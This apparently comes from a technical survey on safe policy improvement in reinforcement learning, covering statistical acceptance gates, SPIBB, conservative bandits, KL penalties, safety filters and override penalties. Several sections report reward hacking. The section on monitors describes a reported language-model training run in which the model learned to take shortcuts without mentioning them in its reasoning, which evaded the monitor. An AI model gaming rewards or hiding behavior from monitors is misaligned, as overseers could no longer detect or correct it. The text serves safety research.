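Running an untested candidate to collect this evidence may be dangerous. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) instead use logged episodes from earlier policies. They multiply each episode's return by an *importance weight*. To calculate it, they divide the candidate's probability of each action by the old policy's, then multiply these ratios over the episode. Episodes that the candidate would have produced more often than the old policy did therefore count for more.

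The weighted average is right in the long run, but the weights can vary enormously. Suppose an episode has ten steps, the old policy picks between two actions at random, and the candidate picks the first action 90 percent of the time. An episode with ten first actions has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or 357, while one with ten second actions has a weight of almost zero. If the weights are unrelated to the returns, the standard deviation in the earlier example rises from 50 to about 1,365. Matching the precision of 900 episodes run with the candidate would then take about 670,000 logged episodes. If the candidate picked the first action only 60 percent of the time, it would take about 3,200.

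The *doubly robust* method can reduce this problem by predicting returns with a model and applying the weights only to the prediction errors. Jiang and Li extended it to sequences of actions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015). On Mountain Car, a standard test problem, it led to much larger improvements than ordinary importance weighting, which couldn't be used to accept policies that differed too much from the current one.

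Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the confidence bound on skewed data like the weighted returns. One, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data, never set the bound too high in 100,000 trials, although a 95 percent bound may be too high 5 percent of the time. Because this method is so conservative, good candidates need more data to pass. A t-test and a method that repeatedly resamples the data gave tighter bounds, but neither guarantees the stated error rate. All three assume that the future will resemble the logged past.

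Searching through many policies will usually turn up one that looks good by luck. Thomas and colleagues therefore search with a fifth of the data and save the rest for a single test of the selected policy. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". *SNPL* (2025) avoids splitting the data by adding random noise to the selection and correcting the confidence bounds for reusing the data. It returns the baseline policy if nothing passes.

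*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the same rule to a language model that can write N answers and keep the highest-scoring one. The rule selects N = 1, the model's ordinary behavior, unless the lower bound on the improvement from some larger N is above zero. Its guarantee of no harm is for large samples, so it is weaker when there is little data.

### When the agent keeps trying

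A learning agent may propose hundreds of updates. If each test has a 5 percent chance of accepting a useless update, and the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one in 20 tests is 64 percent. Even specialists can miscalculate this risk. Thomas and colleagues' paper originally limited the total chance of error over k rounds to 2δ, where δ is the chance allowed in each round. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) changed this limit to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100 percent after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

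Agents that rewrite their own instructions often have a weaker gate, which accepts any change that raises the score on a small set of questions. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces this gate with a betting test. The current version and the candidate answer the same questions, and the test ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. The stake starts at 1. It is multiplied by 1.5 each time only the candidate is right and halved each time only the current version is right. If the stake reaches 20, the gate accepts the change.

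If the candidate is no better, these bets are fair at best, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the gate checks after every question. The candidate passes with eight wins in a row, or with ten wins in total if it loses once.

ZayxShawn tested this on small language models using sets of 40 questions, with five runs per setting. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72 and 100 percent of them didn't help, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost no changes. When one large improvement was available, PACE accepted only that change. With a smaller improvement available, PACE's extra caution limited its gain to 14 points, compared with 18 for the usual rule.

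#### An error budget for the agent's lifetime

PACE limits the error for each candidate, but errors can still accumulate over a long run. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the whole sequence. One of their schedules allows the kth test an error rate of

δ/(k(k + 1)).

With δ = 0.05, this allows 2.5 percent for the first test, 0.83 percent for the second and 0.045 percent for the tenth. The total never exceeds 5 percent, however many tests there are, so the chance of ever accepting a candidate that is no better than the current policy is at most 5 percent. Each test must be valid for a candidate that engineers froze beforehand, and the agent must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining budget.

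The later tests miss many real improvements. In one calculation, a small improvement had a 29 percent chance of passing a test with a 5 percent error rate but a 4.6 percent chance of passing the tenth test on this schedule.

In simulations, 3.4–4.0 percent of runs had at least one useless update with a fixed 5 percent test, compared with 0.15–0.20 percent with the lifetime budget. But almost all the useless updates the budget prevented had no effect, and final performance was lower because the budget also rejected more good updates. Having some confirmation test mattered more in an experiment on settings for numerical software. At one accuracy setting, accepting whatever looked better in a quick screening led to a harmful update in 76.5 percent of runs. Both the fixed test and the lifetime budget prevented all of these harmful updates.

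Wu and colleagues also ran their gate on an image classifier. In 25,000 comparisons, the first candidate alone was right 3,941 times and the current version alone was right 954 times, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate had looked 0.43 percentage points better than the current version during development. On the confirmation images, it alone was right 401 times and the current version alone was right 405 times, so the gate kept the current version.

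Accepting an update can also change the situations the agent meets, and so the conditions for judging the next update. The gate in Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) widens its confidence bound when the baseline's results start to drift. Wu and colleagues note that that whole combination has not been proved safe.

#### Small losses that add up

Some gates accept any update that is not much worse than the current version. If each update can lose one point, ten updates can lose ten points even though every one passed. Feng, Emerson and Simon call this *bio-creep* in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). In their simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under approval policies with no error guarantee. Policies that controlled the error rate limited it and still approved most of the useful changes.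 Comparing each candidate with both the original version and the current one makes a slow decline easier to detect.

*Self-Harness* (2026) accepts changes to the software around a language model if they don't lower its pass rate on test tasks. The paper acknowledges that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger check.

### Rolling back a bad update

Any gate can make mistakes, so engineers need to keep the old policy and monitor the new one after deployment. Restoring the weights may not be enough if the agent is still learning. In the image-classifier experiment, Wu and colleagues saved the optimizer's state along with the weights and checked that the stored copy matched the version they had approved. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that records what each change should fix and what it might break, so that engineers can compare the predictions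 with the results and undo the change.

Detecting a bad update takes data too. If the new policy's true average return is 95 instead of 100, with the same standard deviation of 50, a one-sided 5 percent test needs about 270 episodes for an even chance of detecting the drop. When results arrive late, a gradual release limits how many episodes a bad policy can affect. Suppose a system runs 1,000 episodes a day and each outcome is known a week later. A full release would run 7,000 episodes under the new policy before the first results arrive, while a release to 10 percent of episodes would run 700.

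Rolling back an update can't undo physical damage or recover resources already spent, and it may be slow. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the examples of software on many separate devices, which engineers can't patch quickly, and crop management, where the results may take years.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

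A gate that tests whole policies may reject a good change because the same candidate also contains a bad one. Laroche and colleagues designed an algorithm, SPIBB, that restricts the learner to changes that the data can support. It uses a fixed set of logged experience and the baseline policy that produced it:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
2. Mark an action as uncertain if its count is below a threshold N.
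3. Give every uncertain action the same probability as in the baseline.
4. Give all the remaining probability to the well-tested action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat until it stops changing.

For example, suppose the log has 50 visits to a state and the threshold is 10:

| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated value | New probability |
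|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 60% | 30 | 7 | 0% |
| Coast | 30% | 15 | 9 | 90% |
| Throttle | 10% | 5 | 12 | 10% |

An ordinary learner would always choose throttle, based on five tries. SPIBB keeps the probability of throttle at 10 percent and shifts braking's probability to coasting, which has enough data.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

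ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − estimated improvement.

Here V is the largest possible return, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and γ is the discount on later rewards. A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but leaves more of the baseline unchanged.

The guarantee requires an enormous amount of data. On a grid of 25 squares with four actions, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, N must be about 33 million for the first term to fall to a tenth of V. Later researchers have found tighter bounds, but designers still often choose N by hand, which usually means giving up a useful guarantee.

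Despite this, SPIBB was safer than existing methods in experiments and performed better on average. Laroche and colleagues repeated their tests on small problems 100,000 times and measured both the average and the worst 1 percent of runs. A variant that can lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it often did better still, although the proof doesn't cover this variant. SPIBB also suits long tasks better than importance weighting does. With V fixed, its error bound grows in proportion to the planning horizon, while the amount of data needed for importance weighting can grow exponentially.

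Known similarities between states can reduce the data needed. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the counts for actions that depend on the same unknown probabilities. If a robot is equally likely to slip on each of 20 icy squares, 50 tries on each square give 1,000 tries for estimating that chance. They also remove actions that can't be part of the best policy whatever the probabilities are. Together, these steps reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude while keeping the same guarantee. But if one square is more slippery than the others, pooling can underestimate the chance of slipping there.

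Counting also becomes impractical when states are images or continuous measurements, because the same state hardly ever appears twice. Laroche and colleagues used estimated counts in a version for neural networks. For agents that learn while acting, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, instead keep each update within a set neighborhood of the current policy. They prove that this gives steady improvement under their assumptions. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or beat strong standard methods, including PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

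All these guarantees are relative to the baseline. If the baseline causes an accident once in 1,000 trips, a new policy with the same accident rate passes. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines policy improvement from logged data with a shield.

### Exploring within a performance budget

SPIBB can't learn whether a rarely tried action is good, because it collects no new data. *Conservative bandits* let an agent try uncertain options while limiting how much it can lose. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only that option's reward.

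*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10 percent below its usual level at any time. If the default option earns an average of μ₀ per round, the agent's expected total after t rounds must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where α is 0.1. Any surplus above this limit is the agent's budget for trying other options.

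Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for each option's average reward.
2. Propose the option with the highest upper bound, since it could plausibly be the best.
3. Calculate the budget after trying it, using the lower bound for every uncertain option the agent has tried.
4. If the budget would still be at least zero, try the option. Otherwise, use the default.

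If the default earns 0.5 per round, each use of it adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying an option that might earn nothing uses 0.45, so the agent must first use the default for nine rounds. Once the option's lower bound rises to 0.3, another try uses only 0.15. The agent also revalues its earlier tries of that option at the new lower bound, which restores some of the budget.

The algorithm meets the limit in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. Its *regret* is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. In the worst case, meeting the limit adds regret roughly proportional to the number of options divided by αμ₀, so halving the permitted loss about doubles the added regret. A simpler method, which uses the default until it has accumulated enough reward to cover losses from all later exploration, multiplies the main regret term instead of adding to it.

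A budget for average reward doesn't limit the harm a single trial can do. If a trial can kill someone, a surplus from 1,000 ordinary rounds doesn't make it acceptable. The method is also harder to use when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that exploration can leave an agent in a state where even the baseline performs badly. Returning to the baseline then stops the experiment but doesn't restore the earlier performance.

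Some newer work uses a stricter limit. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in each round to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's, so the agent can't use earlier gains to offset a bad choice. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) objects that limits of this kind still let the total loss grow with time, since an agent could fall 10 percent short in every round. The paper aims for a constant total loss relative to the baseline, but notes that this is generally impossible for a bandit agent that also has to learn well, because such an agent sees only the results of its own choices.

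*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) extends the idea to agents that learn which of two options someone prefers. In one experiment, an unconstrained algorithm started at 86 percent of the baseline's total and stayed below the permitted level for about 190 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 101 percent, but its regret was 2.7 times that of the unconstrained algorithm. Always using the baseline produced about 2.5 times the conservative version's regret.

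### Penalizing distance from a reference policy

Developers of language models often restrain learning with a penalty instead of a pass-or-fail test. They start with a model that has learned to imitate human text and train it to earn a higher reward. The reward is only an approximation of what they want, so a model can earn a high score with bad answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*. To discourage this, training maximizes

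expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is a fixed reference policy, usually the starting model. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far π has moved:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The sum covers every possible answer y. KL is zero if the two policies are identical. If π always gives an answer that the reference gives one time in 1,000, KL is ln 1,000, or 6.9 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Like leakage in adaptive control, the penalty pulls the learner back toward a known starting point but still lets it change.

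The policy that maximizes this formula multiplies the reference's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as a form of Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior belief and the reward as evidence.

*GARDO* (2025) uses the same result to explain reward hacking. Suppose there are two answers. The reference gives the bad one once in 1,000 times, but the reward mistakenly scores it one point higher:

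| β | Factor favoring the bad answer | Its final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

A larger penalty weight β helps prevent the model from exploiting errors in the reward, but it also keeps the model close to the reference, including any faults it has. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this trade-off, in which a strong penalty limits performance when the reference is weak.

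A finite KL budget rules out only answers that have zero probability under the reference. Because KL is an average, even a surprisingly small budget can make a very unlikely answer common. For example, 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-billion outcome happen about half the time.

#### Why a small distance can permit bad behavior

Another problem, which Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, is that the reference only imitates the people whose behavior developers trust. If those people never take some action, the imitator may still give it a small probability because it can't rule the action out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has a KL of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL from the people, because the agent sometimes does what they never do.

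The problem is worst in new situations. Imagine two programs that fit the record of human behavior equally well. One always acts like a human, while the other does so only until some event that has never happened before, and then maximizes reward. An ideal Bayesian imitator halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If the second program were only 10 bits longer, its weight would be about a thousandth of the first one's, and switching to it would add about 7 nats to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator. The divergence would then barely increase, however long the agent kept following that program.

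More training data makes unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that simple ones remain possible and that the safe limit on KL grows extremely slowly. Their theorem is about an ideal imitator that no computer can run, so they also tested a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes).

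With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to give empty replies. The student then replied with nothing too, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The first few empty replies used much of the KL budget, and later ones used little. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same budget. The average KL per token can therefore look small even when the conversation as a whole is strange.

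This result supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to simple, unhuman behavior with little penalty. It doesn't show that a catastrophic plan would incur as small a penalty, because silence is a very simple pattern. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment didn't test whether policies with nearly the highest possible reward are also simple.

One proposal is a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted people, with "plausible" defined as in Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with probability equal to the remainder. If the true model is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL divergence of this reference is also within that divergence of the trusted people's actual policy. Nobody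 yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model, and an agent whose reference is too cautious would constantly ask for help.

#### Replies and later evidence

One reader of the paper's post on the forum LessWrong suspected that strange behavior with a low KL would still look strange in a summary, so checking summaries might detect what checking tokens misses. Another forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, includes the view that the KL penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. If so, a model could justify reward hacking in fluent prose. Both are informal opinions, but the second fits the theory, because a plan can change completely while most individual words remain likely.

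Later experiments suggest that errors in the reward matter more than distance from the reference policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the KL penalty helped a lot with an ordinary learned reward. With a reward model trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers, the penalty was unnecessary, and the best policies could be far from the reference. A gate that rejected every policy with a high KL would have rejected those policies.

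*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training toward policies whose score changes little when the weights change slightly, because the learned reward tends to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments, including math tasks where a model could otherwise fool an AI judge. The paper also found that periodically replacing the penalty's reference model with a newer version of the model led to policies on which the reward was more accurate. But the penalty then measures distance from the newer version, so a series of small, permitted changes can take the model far from the version that developers first checked.

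## Training an agent that is being overridden

An agent can keep learning while a safety layer overrides it, but the overrides change the data it learns from. The agent proposes one action, the layer executes another, and the reward depends on the executed one. Engineers have to decide which action the learning algorithm should credit with the result, and whether to penalize the agent for being overridden.

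### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the car is at d = 8 and v = 3, each action lasts one second, and a filter executes the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. The highest safe throttle is about 0.14. Whether the agent proposes 0.2, 0.6 or 1, the filter applies 0.14 and the agent earns the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

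The simplest approach is to credit the reward to the action the agent proposed and treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent's estimates are then correct for the agent and filter together, but the agent can't learn from the data that 0.6 is more dangerous than 0.2. Because the estimated value is flat above 0.14, an agent that improves by small adjustments may keep proposing 0.6 even if coasting would earn more.

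Crediting the executed action gives a true record of what the car did, but the agent didn't choose it. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from such actions, but *on-policy* algorithms, such as PPO, assume that the agent's current policy chose them. Suppose an agent proposes coasting and throttle equally often, the layer turns every throttle into coasting, and the results are worse than expected. If an on-policy algorithm credits the proposals, both get equal blame, and the effects cancel out on average. If it credits the executed actions, coasting gets all the blame. The agent then proposes throttle more often, even though the layer would turn that into coasting too.

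When an off-policy algorithm learns from executed actions, the agent never observes the result of a throttle above 0.14, so its value estimates for those throttles are guesses.

A penalty for each override gives the agent a reason to change its proposals. The penalty is often w times the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.21 for proposing 0.6 and 0.74 for proposing full throttle. In principle this needn't reduce performance, because the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing exactly what the filter would have executed. But agents explore by varying their actions at random. If the car's agent aims for 0.14 and its proposals land 0.2 above or below that, half of them incur a penalty. It can avoid every penalty by aiming for −0.06, but then it drives more slowly than necessary. The penalty makes the agent too cautious, and more so if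 w is large.

Engineers can also build the filter into the agent's network and calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action. For proposals above 0.14, the executed action wouldn't change at all, so the agent again gets no direction for improvement.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the network. They also compare the two approaches on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With an algorithm that learns a single action for each state, putting the filter in the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, partly because several runs with a built-in filter failed to learn. Markgraf and colleagues explain that a built-in filter can make the gradient exactly zero, which leaves the agent nothing to learn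 from. When the filter is in the environment, errors in the learned value estimate keep it from being perfectly flat, so the agent can still change.

Adding terms that penalize the gap between the proposed and executed actions fixed these failures. The built-in filter then did at least as well as a filter in the environment with penalties, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Penalties slightly worsened navigation, where the best route passes close to obstacles, when the algorithm picked actions at random from a learned distribution. One reason may be that, as in the car example, an agent whose actions vary has to keep its distance from the limit to avoid penalties.

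### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the end

Oh and colleagues prove that training under a perfect safety filter doesn't limit how good an agent can become, though many researchers have assumed that safety filters do. A perfect filter passes every action that keeps the system in the largest possible safe set, and replaces every other action with one that does. If an agent trained under this filter comes within ε of the highest expected return possible with it, the agent and filter together come within ε of the best policy that never breaks a safety rule.

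The proof compares two versions of one equation. The best expected return from a state s satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)].

In the Bellman optimality equation for the best safe policy, the maximum is over safe actions only. For an agent under the filter, the maximum is over every action it can propose, but the reward and next state depend on the action the filter executes. The filter replaces unsafe proposals with safe actions and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the actions it can execute are exactly the safe ones, and the two maxima are equal. Because γ is less than 1 and rewards are bounded, the equation has only one solution, so the best return is the same in both cases. The agent's return under the filter is the return from the executed actions, so a policy that is nearly optimal in training is nearly optimal in use.

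For the car at d = 8 and v = 3, the agent can propose any action from −1 to 1, but the filter only executes actions from −1 to 0.14. If 0.14 is the best safe action, an agent that proposes full throttle gets the same reward as one that proposes 0.14. Both are optimal under the theorem, but without the filter, the agent that proposes full throttle can no longer stop before the wall. The guarantee covers the agent and filter together, so engineers have to keep the filter on.

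The theorem also assumes that training starts in the safe set and that the environment, the rewards and the filter don't change. It requires a learning algorithm that would succeed without a filter and still explores enough with one. Even then, the proof doesn't establish how fast the agent learns.

#### Results in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding walls. In another, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. The robot's observations contained 40 or more numbers, far too many to compute the largest safe set exactly, so the researchers trained a fallback and an estimate of how safe each state was.

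They built two filters from these parts. One relied directly on the learned estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the simulated robot stopped safely. Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter prevented all violations. The estimate-based filter let some through, but there were fewer than with either of two unfiltered learning methods.

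Filtered agents matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and reached significantly higher returns than the others. The theorem doesn't predict this, because an unfiltered agent could in principle copy anything a filtered one does. The filter probably helped by keeping the robot from wasting training on crashes. Neither filter was perfect, so the experiments support the practical method more than they test the theorem.

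#### When the filter is too cautious or misses dangers

A filter that is too cautious removes some safe actions from the set over which the maximum is taken. For example, at d = 10 and v = 2, the exact filter permits full throttle for a second, but a filter that assumes half-strength brakes permits a throttle of only 0.76. Training cannot recover the difference, but the agent loses nothing if the best action is below 0.76.

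In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) found this drawback in simulated four-legged robots. Their filter used a learned prediction of whether the robot would fall within a set time. The filter worked best when it predicted half a second ahead. Predictions one second ahead were harder to learn and often too pessimistic when conditions changed, so the filter intervened more and the robots received less reward. Under strong disturbances, the robots could also fall more often.

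A filter that misses dangers is worse, because the maximum then includes some unsafe actions. If one of them earns a high reward, training leads the agent toward it. A filter that seldom misses a danger when actions are random may therefore miss many more once an agent has trained against it. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter alongside the agent and keeps old examples of unsafe behavior in the training data so the filter doesn't forget them as the agent changes. *FAITH* acknowledges that its safety result doesn't guarantee the safety of the deployed controller, because the learned filter is only an approximation.

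### What happens when the layer is removed

Agents can come to depend on a safety layer. To investigate this, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, with ten random starting points for each setup. They then tested every agent with the layer on and with it off.

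These are the results for agents that learned two-dimensional docking with PPO and a Simplex layer. The layer enforced speed limits, including one that got stricter as the spacecraft approached its target:

| Training setup | Success, layer on | Success, layer off | Steps over a speed limit per run, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No layer, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
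| Layer, credit to the proposed action | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Layer, credit to the proposed action, penalty for overrides | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Layer, credit to the executed action | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Agents that trained with a layer but no override penalty docked almost as often after the researchers removed the layer, but they broke a speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. With the layer on, it had overridden them on 242 of 349 steps. They had learned to dock but relied on the layer to keep them within the speed limits, which the success rate alone wouldn't show. The override penalty nearly eliminated this reliance.

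Frequent overrides are a problem even if the layer never fails, because the fallback has its own risks. If each overridden step had the 1 in 100,000 accident risk from the earlier example, a run with 242 such steps would have about a 1 in 400 chance of an accident.

The agents that received credit for executed actions never docked. With the layer off, their runs ended after 18 steps on average, and they were speeding at nearly every step. On the pendulum, PPO agents with this setup lasted an average of 65 steps out of 200 without the layer, while agents trained with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, lasted all 200. This fits the problem with on-policy credit described earlier.

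Penalties didn't always prevent dependence. One Simplex layer simulated its fallback instead of using a precomputed safe set. Removing this layer reduced success in two-dimensional docking from 92 to 34 percent for agents trained without a penalty, and from 73 to 46 percent for agents trained with one. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did equally well with or without the layer. Even within one setup, some agents became dependent and others didn't, depending on the random starting point, so a single training run is poor evidence that a method avoids dependence.

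Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training without a layer and penalizing violations was the most reliable setup. That is possible in a simulator, but not on a machine that violations could destroy. When training itself has to be safe, they recommend a layer with an override penalty. They also found that Simplex layers produced more independent agents than filters that made small corrections. They attribute this to Simplex layers intervening late, which lets the agent experience more of its own choices. Another possible reason is that a Simplex override sets the agent back more, while a small correction lets it do nearly what it proposed.

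### Agents that first meet the layer in use

The opposite mismatch occurs when engineers train an agent without a safety layer and add one later. The agent may keep proposing an action that the layer rejects, which can cause chattering. The corrections can also take the agent into states it never visited in training.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports this problem with robots that had learned tasks by imitating demonstrations. A barrier filter often pushed them into unfamiliar states, from which they struggled to recover. The paper's own filter instead keeps the robot on its planned path and slows it down. In tests on real robots, the success rate was about 80 percent with or without this filter. Slowing down works for a robot arm near a person, but it wouldn't help a vehicle whose planned path is unsafe.

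Training with the filter is a more general remedy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the agent learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) applies the idea to imitation learning. During training, it computes the filter's correction to each action the agent proposes and trains the agent to propose the corrected action.

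Ju and colleagues do something similar for an agent that learns from rewards. They add an *anticipation loss*, the squared difference between the agent's average proposal and the filtered action. Unlike a penalty in the reward, this loss doesn't reflect the corrections an action will cause later. It can therefore move a proposal to the edge of what the filter allows, but no farther inside.

Robots trained with the loss and the filter fell less often under random pushes and noisy commands than robots trained without a filter, including on rough ground not seen in training. But Ju and colleagues keep the filter on after training, so the results don't show how well the robots would walk without it.

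*Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers to wait as long as they safely can between commands. Disabling both the overrides and their penalty shortened the average wait on a cart-and-pole task from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds, but because both changed at once, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. The clearest evidence that an agent can learn from its overrides comes from tests with the safety layer removed. In such tests of the Neural Simplex design, retraining greatly reduced the number of unsafe commands.

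### Reducing the overrides as the agent improves

A teacher who always takes over in difficult moments can prevent a student from learning to handle them. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the takeovers gradually. The student learns to change lanes on a simulated highway. At each step, the software calculates a danger score between 0 and 1, based on how closely the car is following or being followed. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher, an older policy, drives for the rest of the episode.

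After each round of training, the threshold changes to

τ + κ(r* − r),

within fixed limits. Here r is the recent share of steps on which the teacher drove, r* is a target share, and κ sets the speed of adjustment. With κ = 0.5 and r* = 0.05, a share of 0.25 lowers the threshold by 0.1, so the teacher takes over sooner. A share of 0.01 raises it by 0.02 and gives the student more freedom.

In medium traffic, the student crashed in 1 percent of test episodes, compared with 6 percent for a student trained with a fixed takeover rule. It also drove faster, averaging 21.8 meters per second compared with 19.3. The teacher alone also crashed in 1 percent of episodes but averaged only 18.8 meters per second. Huang and colleagues compare the teacher and student as separate policies, which suggests the student drove alone in these tests.

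One weakness of the adjustment rule is that a higher threshold makes takeovers rarer even if the student drives no better, and rarer takeovers raise the threshold further. A low takeover rate is therefore weak evidence that the student is ready for more freedom. A separate measure, such as the average danger score when the student drives, would be better evidence.

An agent that needs fewer takeovers in training may also still need a safety layer after training. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from a real highway around the student's car, it crashed in 9 percent of episodes. That rate was lower than for the other methods they tested, but nine times the student's rate in medium simulated traffic.

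### When the penalty teaches the agent to avoid the monitor

An override penalty gives the agent an incentive to avoid triggering the monitor. The agent can do this by behaving safely or by behaving unsafely in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a language-model training run in which this distinction mattered. The training penalized shortcuts, and Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A monitor that counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have shown a large improvement while the share it missed more than tripled.

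The model didn't need any intention to hide its behavior for this to happen. Suppose doing a task properly earns 1 point, a successful shortcut earns 2, and the penalty is 3. The reward then depends on what the monitor checks and how the layer responds:

| Behavior | Penalty based on the reasoning | Block based on the reasoning | Block based on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
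| Shortcut, mentioned | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With a penalty based on the agent's written reasoning, a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention earns the most reward, so training favors it. Blocking only the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions creates the same incentive if the agent is still learning, because a blocked shortcut earns nothing and an unmentioned one earns 2. Only a block that detects the shortcut itself makes proper work the best choice. After training ends, either kind of block stops the actions it detects without changing what the model writes.

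The car's filter is closer to the last column. It checks distance, speed and the proposed action, and the agent can't make a dangerous throttle command look safe by describing it differently. Penalizing overrides is therefore much less risky for the car, as long as the sensors and the brake model are accurate. With a camera-based monitor, the same penalty could lead the agent toward situations where the camera has a poor view.

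Google's account covers one accidental case, so it doesn't show how often such penalties backfire or how large the effect would be in another model. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Under this policy, training can't directly correct a bad plan in the reasoning, but the model is less likely to learn to leave the plan out, so a monitor that reads the reasoning is more likely to find it.

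## Overriding language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text and making *tool calls*, such as running a command, querying a database or sending an email. A KL penalty restrains a model only during training, but a *command gate* can stop a particular tool call before it runs.

### What carries over from physical control

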